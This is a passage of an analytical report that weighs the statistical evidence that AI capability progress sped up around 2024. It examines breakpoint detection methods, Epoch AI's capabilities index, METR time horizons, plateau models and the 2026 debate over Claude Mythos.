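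If a detector had a yearly false positive rate of 70% and a yearly power of 95%, an alarm during the year would raise the probability of a real acceleration only from 10% to 13% (own arithmetic).

Statisticians have methods that allow for repeated testing. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) compares ordinary tests, which require a fixed sample size, with an "anytime-valid" test that users can continue as more data arrive. The anytime-valid test kept its false positive rate below the target. One common type of anytime-valid test maintains a running score that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, the score doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the analyst checks it. Such a test usually has less power at any single date than a test designed for that date alone. Ho and colleagues suggest sequential testing methods as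 an improvement.

### How realistic the simulations are

The simulated scores come from the same equation that Ho and colleagues then fit, so the test can't show what happens when the equation is wrong. In their real data, the equation underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. A new Claude model tested mostly on programming could therefore look like the start of an acceleration. Choosing the benchmarks at random for each simulated model makes this kind of error less likely.

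Real models also seem to vary much more than the simulated ones. GPT-4.5 came out two months after o1, but its estimated capability was 0.19 units lower, nearly four times the noise in the example. If most simulated models lie close to the trend, a large share of them can set new records. On the real ECI frontier, the median lead lasts about seven weeks, so there are only one or two new records in two to three months, too few for any method to reliably estimate a new slope.

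The simulations use normally distributed noise. One statistical test did not reject this assumption for the real data, but three others did. Ho and colleagues consider this unimportant because they focus on the trend at the frontier. But the frontier consists of unusually high scores, so it is sensitive to how often extreme errors occur.

The simulations also have no delay between a model's release and the publication of its scores. Any such delay would add to the two to three months.

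A more basic limitation is that every injected change was a lasting acceleration. Ho and colleagues did not test whether the method would also flag a step or a transient as an acceleration. It could easily do so if the fitted lines meet at the break, as the simulated ones do. Suppose the old rate is 0.55 units a year and an alarm requires the slope to double. By the formulas for joined lines given earlier, a step equal to two months of normal progress would set off the alarm three months later if the fitted break were at the date of the step. If least squares chose the break date, the step would have to equal about three and a half months of progress (own arithmetic). A single strong model could therefore trigger an alarm without any change in the pace of progress.

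The paper describes the experiment inconsistently. The main text gives accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, affecting 25% or 100% of models, while the appendix gives 2.5 and 5 times, affecting 10% or 100%. The appendix also lists tests with 40 to 120 models a year but no results for them. A footnote refers readers to the appendix for a detailed analysis of false positives, but the appendix doesn't contain one. The formula for simulated capabilities includes a noise term only before the break. This is probably a misprint, but if the simulations had no noise after the break, detection would have been much too easy. These problems make the headline results hard to interpret or reproduce from the paper alone, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

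Ho and colleagues call their method "fairly ad hoc", recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation, and advise combining it with other evidence. Epoch AI's public summary states that the simulations could "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months" and that the method could provide an early warning. It mentions that the researchers tested only a single breakpoint and that real accelerations might be more gradual. It omits the 38% false positive rate, so its readers can't tell that the method often reports an acceleration when there is none.

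### The missing experiment

Ho and colleagues' study does not establish how often a short-lived change is still visible after analysts average a capability series. Testing this would require injecting short-lived changes of several lengths before grouping the data by month, quarter or year.

A realistic version would start with the actual release dates and records of which models took which benchmarks. The researchers would generate scores from a smooth trend in general capability, plus a second ability such as programming so that the fitted equation was not exactly right. They would then raise the capability of new models for 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 months, trying several sizes of increase and every possible starting month. They would fit the index to these scores and select the frontier models before averaging over time. Separate runs would contain bursts of faster growth, steps, lasting accelerations,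 changes in the test, or no change.

Theory can provide a check for the simplest case, which has no index fit or frontier. The table uses the invented five-year series with 2 points of monthly noise, a known trend and a 6-point rise. It gives the approximate minimum power of an interval scan whose overall false positive rate is at most 10%. Where two figures appear, they are for the most and least favourable starting months, in that order (own arithmetic).

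| Length of the rise | Monthly data | Quarterly means | Annual means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 months | 64% | 56% or 20% | 23% or 11% |
| 3 months | 91% | 97% or 64% | 55% or 26% |
| 6 months | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% or 88% |
| 12 months | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A scan of quarterly means detects a three-month rise slightly more often than a scan of monthly data if the rise fits exactly into one quarter, because it has fewer intervals to search and can use a lower threshold. If the rise straddles two quarters, the quarterly scan detects it much less often than the monthly one. A simulation of this simple case should give figures at least this high, apart from random variation. Adding the index fit, the frontier and unequal gaps between models one at a time would then show how much each one reduces power.

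The researchers would set each detector's threshold separately for monthly, quarterly and annual data to keep the false positive rate the same for all three. They would also record which type of change each detector reported, because a method that finds 90% of two-month transients but classifies them all as lasting accelerations would give misleading early warnings.

The experiment would be practical to run. Five lengths, three heights and twelve starting months give 180 combinations. With 400 simulated series for each, the standard error of every measured rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Ho and colleagues report that fitting their index usually takes several seconds at most. At five seconds per fit, fitting all 72,000 series would take 100 hours on one computer, and repeating the fit every month for a year to measure detection delay would take about 1,200 hours (own arithmetic).

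## What the methods found in the data around 2024

Several analyses found that AI progress sped up in 2024, and by roughly the same amount. It is less clear from them when the change began and whether it was a step, an acceleration or both. Most of the fitted breaks fall in the spring, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) on 12 September 2024.

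### Three estimates of the break

Ho and colleagues applied the method from their simulations to real benchmark scores. They found a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below their threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the change as an acceleration. Even if it had, the flag would have been weak evidence, because the method's false positive rate was 38%.

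Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the ECI. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a record. The best-fitting breakpoint among 5,000 candidate dates was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

The first two estimates are almost the same result. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the growth rates Ho and colleagues found convert to 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year (own arithmetic). The two analyses use similar methods and much of the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

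When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for its date was 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning models were released.

The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra parameter less heavily here, was 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two. Noise alone would produce such an improvement about 0.7% of the time if Epoch AI had fixed the break date in advance, and roughly 4% of the time after allowing for the search for that date (own calculation, assuming evenly spaced models and independent errors). This series alone therefore provides moderate evidence for a break.

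Forum users have repeated the exercise on METR's series and mostly found a break earlier than October. One analysis put it in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and in April for the 80% horizon, and two lines had a lower AIC than one line or a parabola. Another re-estimated the break thousands of times, each time deleting a random fifth of the models. Half of the resulting breaks fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Random deletion tests whether the result depends on a few models, but it can't detect an error that affects all of them.

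Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast that extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the next year's models. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, just before reasoning models appeared. Every later record in their data came from a reasoning model.

### METR's doubling times

METR reports doubling times for three overlapping periods, with confidence intervals for the first two:

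| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old results for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth looks faster when the period starts later. Each row includes the models in the row below, so the table understates the difference between the early and late trends. But choosing the starting year after seeing the data can make the recent trend look unusually steep.

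The enlarged suite makes recent growth look faster partly because it lowered the original GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Calculated from those two models alone, the doubling time is 188 days on the old suite and 148 on the new one (own arithmetic). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. But the acceleration doesn't depend on the new suite, since the old one also showed growth from 2024 that was much faster than the long-run trend.

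The rates also roughly match those in the ECI. At 5 points per doubling, Epoch AI's two slopes correspond to doubling times of 219 and 118 days, by this report's calculation.

### Eight curves and four capability series

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight types of curve predicted later data, to tell a break from a gradual acceleration. In the table, y is the score and t is the time since the first model.

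| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | May differ in level and slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break, chosen by BIC | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Parabola | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by a constant amount each year |
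| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The study applied these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built from more detailed results. The first index combined questions from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath. The second used individual attempts at WeirdML, corrected for guessing and for tasks on which a perfect score is impossible. Because the METR series is logarithmic, the exponential curve means that the horizon in hours grows faster than exponentially.

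Besides the two daily series described earlier, Epoch AI tried one series with only record-setting models at their release dates, and another with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The last series includes models whether or not they set a record, which reduces the bias towards lucky scores. All four series led to the same main conclusions.

Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the earliest models, predicting all the later ones, then adding one observation and repeating. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months. Epoch AI then dropped single models, or blocks of 10% of the daily values, to see whether the ranking changed. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

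The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual series, so the study couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

A single line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on the benchmark's conditions, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. The test may also have missed a real break, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

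The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models relies on knowing that an important new type of model began to appear in September 2024, which a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known. The split's success is good evidence that the two types followed different trends, but it exaggerates how well anyone could have predicted the change.

Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" covers several developments that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and gave models more computing time for each answer. The study can't show which of these mattered most.

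### A step, an acceleration or both?

AI Impacts' method measures the first reasoning jump by how much earlier it came than the previous trend predicted. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview scored 135.8 84 days later. At the previous rate of 8.3 points a year, that gain would have taken 8.3 months, so o1-preview arrived about five and a half months early. Across the 90% interval for o1-preview's score, that lead ranges from two weeks to more than ten months (own arithmetic).

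Even this modest jump depends on how Epoch AI dated another model. In the data behind its April 2024 break, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132.3 and a May 2024 release date. Measured from that record, o1-preview was only 17 days early. The later figures list the May and September versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro separately, at 127.2 and 132.7, so the earlier record appears to be misdated. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves the fitted break only to early May (own calculation).

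DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used the same pretraining as DeepSeek-V3 and came out only 25 days later. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, against 133.1 for V3. The 90% intervals don't overlap, so the additional training for reasoning seems to have produced a real step of several points.

A step could also explain why the fitted break came before the first reasoning model. With a pure step in September 2024, joined lines fitted to data up to November 2025 would put the break in February 2024, about seven months too early. But o1-preview was only about 4 points above the old trend. By the formula given earlier, a step of that size would create about 3 points a year of false acceleration, less than half of the 7 points a year that Epoch AI found (own arithmetic).

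Refitting Epoch AI's 17 records gives little evidence about the type of change. The single-line and joined-lines fits reproduce Epoch AI's published results, and the other two fits were calculated for this report.

| Fit | Growth before, points a year | Growth after | Upward step | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 | 10.9 | None | 50.4 |
| Joined lines, break on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | None | 47.0 |
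| Step between o1-mini and o1, same slope | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 points | 48.0 |
| Separate lines, split just before o1-mini | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 points | 49.1 |

A step alone fits the data almost as well as an acceleration alone. A model with both estimates a moderate step and a moderate acceleration, but it doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the BIC's penalty for the extra parameter.

If the search also allows a drop in level, it finds steady growth of 15.7 points a year with a drop of 16 points after GPT-4, and a BIC of only 39.4 (own calculation). A frontier can't fall, so this would mean that progress stalled for about a year and then resumed at its old pace. The result depends heavily on four models from December 2021 to March 2022, whose confidence intervals are 18 to 33 points wide. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its own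 conclusion.

Later data rule out the pure step more convincingly. If growth had continued at 8.8 points a year after o1, the frontier would have reached 155.7 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval starting at 159.3. Growth also did not slow, as it would have after a false acceleration. It averaged 12.6 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and 15.0 over the following six months (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's fit for the whole period since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

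Reasoning models may not account for all of the faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, but this estimate depends heavily on GPT-4, which was far ahead of its competitors in March 2023. The other nine records set by non-reasoning models, between February 2024 and February 2025, rise by 10.8 points a year (own calculation). At that rate, reasoning models would be improving only about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of more than twice as fast.

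GPT-4 may have been a large step, which would make the year after it look unusually slow. Alternatively, developers may have found better training methods early in 2024 and applied them before they released reasoning models. Either way, the evidence favours both a step of several points in autumn 2024 and a lasting acceleration, which could have started at almost any time from February to September.

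### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data are also compatible with progress that soon levels off. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to the horizons of 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their fit put the inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had considered the same shape and put that point far in the future.

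The two results differ partly because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimising the squared error in minutes. Their curve's typical error is about 5 minutes (own arithmetic). An error of that size would double GPT-4's horizon but change GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by only 3%, so the newest models mainly determine the fit.

The simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast. A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR estimated horizons of about 100 minutes for models released around June 2025, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours (own estimate). Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the analysis, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The interval for that estimate was very wide, but GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 11.3 hours even with cheating counted as failure, and the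 lower bound of its interval was 5 hours.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies one sigmoid for an AI model's basic ability by another for reasoning. The basic-ability sigmoid has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid in June 2026. The mean squared error is 204, compared with 2,875 when both parts grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they measured these errors on the data they used for fitting, and that their comparisons with METR's curve are unfair because the methods minimise different errors.

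The model's long-term forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026, so the clearest test is only beginning. But a sigmoid's percentage growth has already halved by its inflection point. The ECI is closely related to the logarithm of the horizon, so it should probably have slowed in the first half of 2026 if reasoning had been levelling off in this way, but it didn't.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts, more mildly, that the faster trend will end in 2026 or 2027. Developers could easily expand reinforcement learning while it used little of their computing power, but this becomes harder as its share grows. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would. In that case, 2024 would mark the start of a long but temporary rise in the growth rate, and a series that ends before the slowdown would look the same as if the rise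 were permanent.

### Could the benchmarks have caused the agreement?

The ECI and METR's horizons may show an acceleration at the same time because the skills they measure changed. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Newer models are tested on more of these benchmarks, so their index scores may depend more on their strongest skills.

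If reasoning always improved by 20 points a year and other skills by 5, an index that gave reasoning a weight of 20% would rise by 8 points a year. With a weight of 70%, the index would rise by 15.5 points a year, even though neither skill was improving any faster. The ECI isn't a fixed weighted average, but a gradual change in the benchmarks it uses could have a similar effect.

The apparent acceleration on METR's suite could also be an artifact of its mix of tasks. The suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the frontier moved from the short tasks to the long ones at around the time progress appeared to speed up. Small gains in accuracy per step matter most on long tasks, so steady progress could look faster once those tasks started to determine the horizon.

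Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark, did not accelerate, which fits this explanation. The three accelerating series are also less independent than they appear, since they all concentrate on programming and mathematics, and both the ECI and the mathematics index include FrontierMath. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in other fields, because programming and mathematics are well suited to reinforcement learning, as computers can easily check the answers.

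However, shifting benchmarks can't easily explain the whole change. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the gap between their scores can't come from benchmarks changing over the years. A set of tests that favours reasoning could still exaggerate it. The shared-artefact argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact size of the acceleration and whether it applies to AI capabilities in general, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress in mathematics and programming sped up.

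### One strong model in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, started a debate about whether progress had sped up again. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos, which came only two months after Claude Opus 4.6, represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, close to the existing trend.

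Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks. But a reader pointed out that the outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's figures, made to compare Mythos with other developers' models. Part of the difference may come from that comparison. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so a jump in its own series could bring it level with competitors without moving the frontier much.

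Todd considers four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that will keep accelerating progress on agent tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. In an internal survey, Anthropic staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Todd thinks 1.6 times is more realistic and would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

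A change that small would be almost invisible. Raising growth from 14 to 16.8 points a year adds 1.4 points in six months, while the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide (own arithmetic). The lack of a visible break is therefore weak evidence that AI had not started to speed up research.

Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend. On Epoch AI's ECI, they weren't above it. The top score rose at a rate of 15 points a year between GPT-5.4 Pro in March and Claude Fable 5 in June (this report's calculation), about the same rate as before.

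METR's time horizons were ambiguous evidence of a jump for similar reasons. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 looked far above the trend at a 50% success rate but roughly on it at 80%. One suspected that measurement noise had inflated the 50% estimate. Todd extrapolated a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, longer than any task in METR's suite.

The later ECI records give more reason to suspect a new change than Mythos alone did, because two high scores came in a row. Growth of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 would have taken the frontier to 168.3 by 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on that date, about five months ahead of the trend (own arithmetic), and GPT-6 Astra had already scored 169. Epoch AI's change of method may account for about a point of the difference. A search that requires three models after a break couldn't yet place one between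 Fable 5 and Astra. METR may not provide an independent check soon, since it warns that it can publish measurements well after a model's release and that it skips some models entirely.
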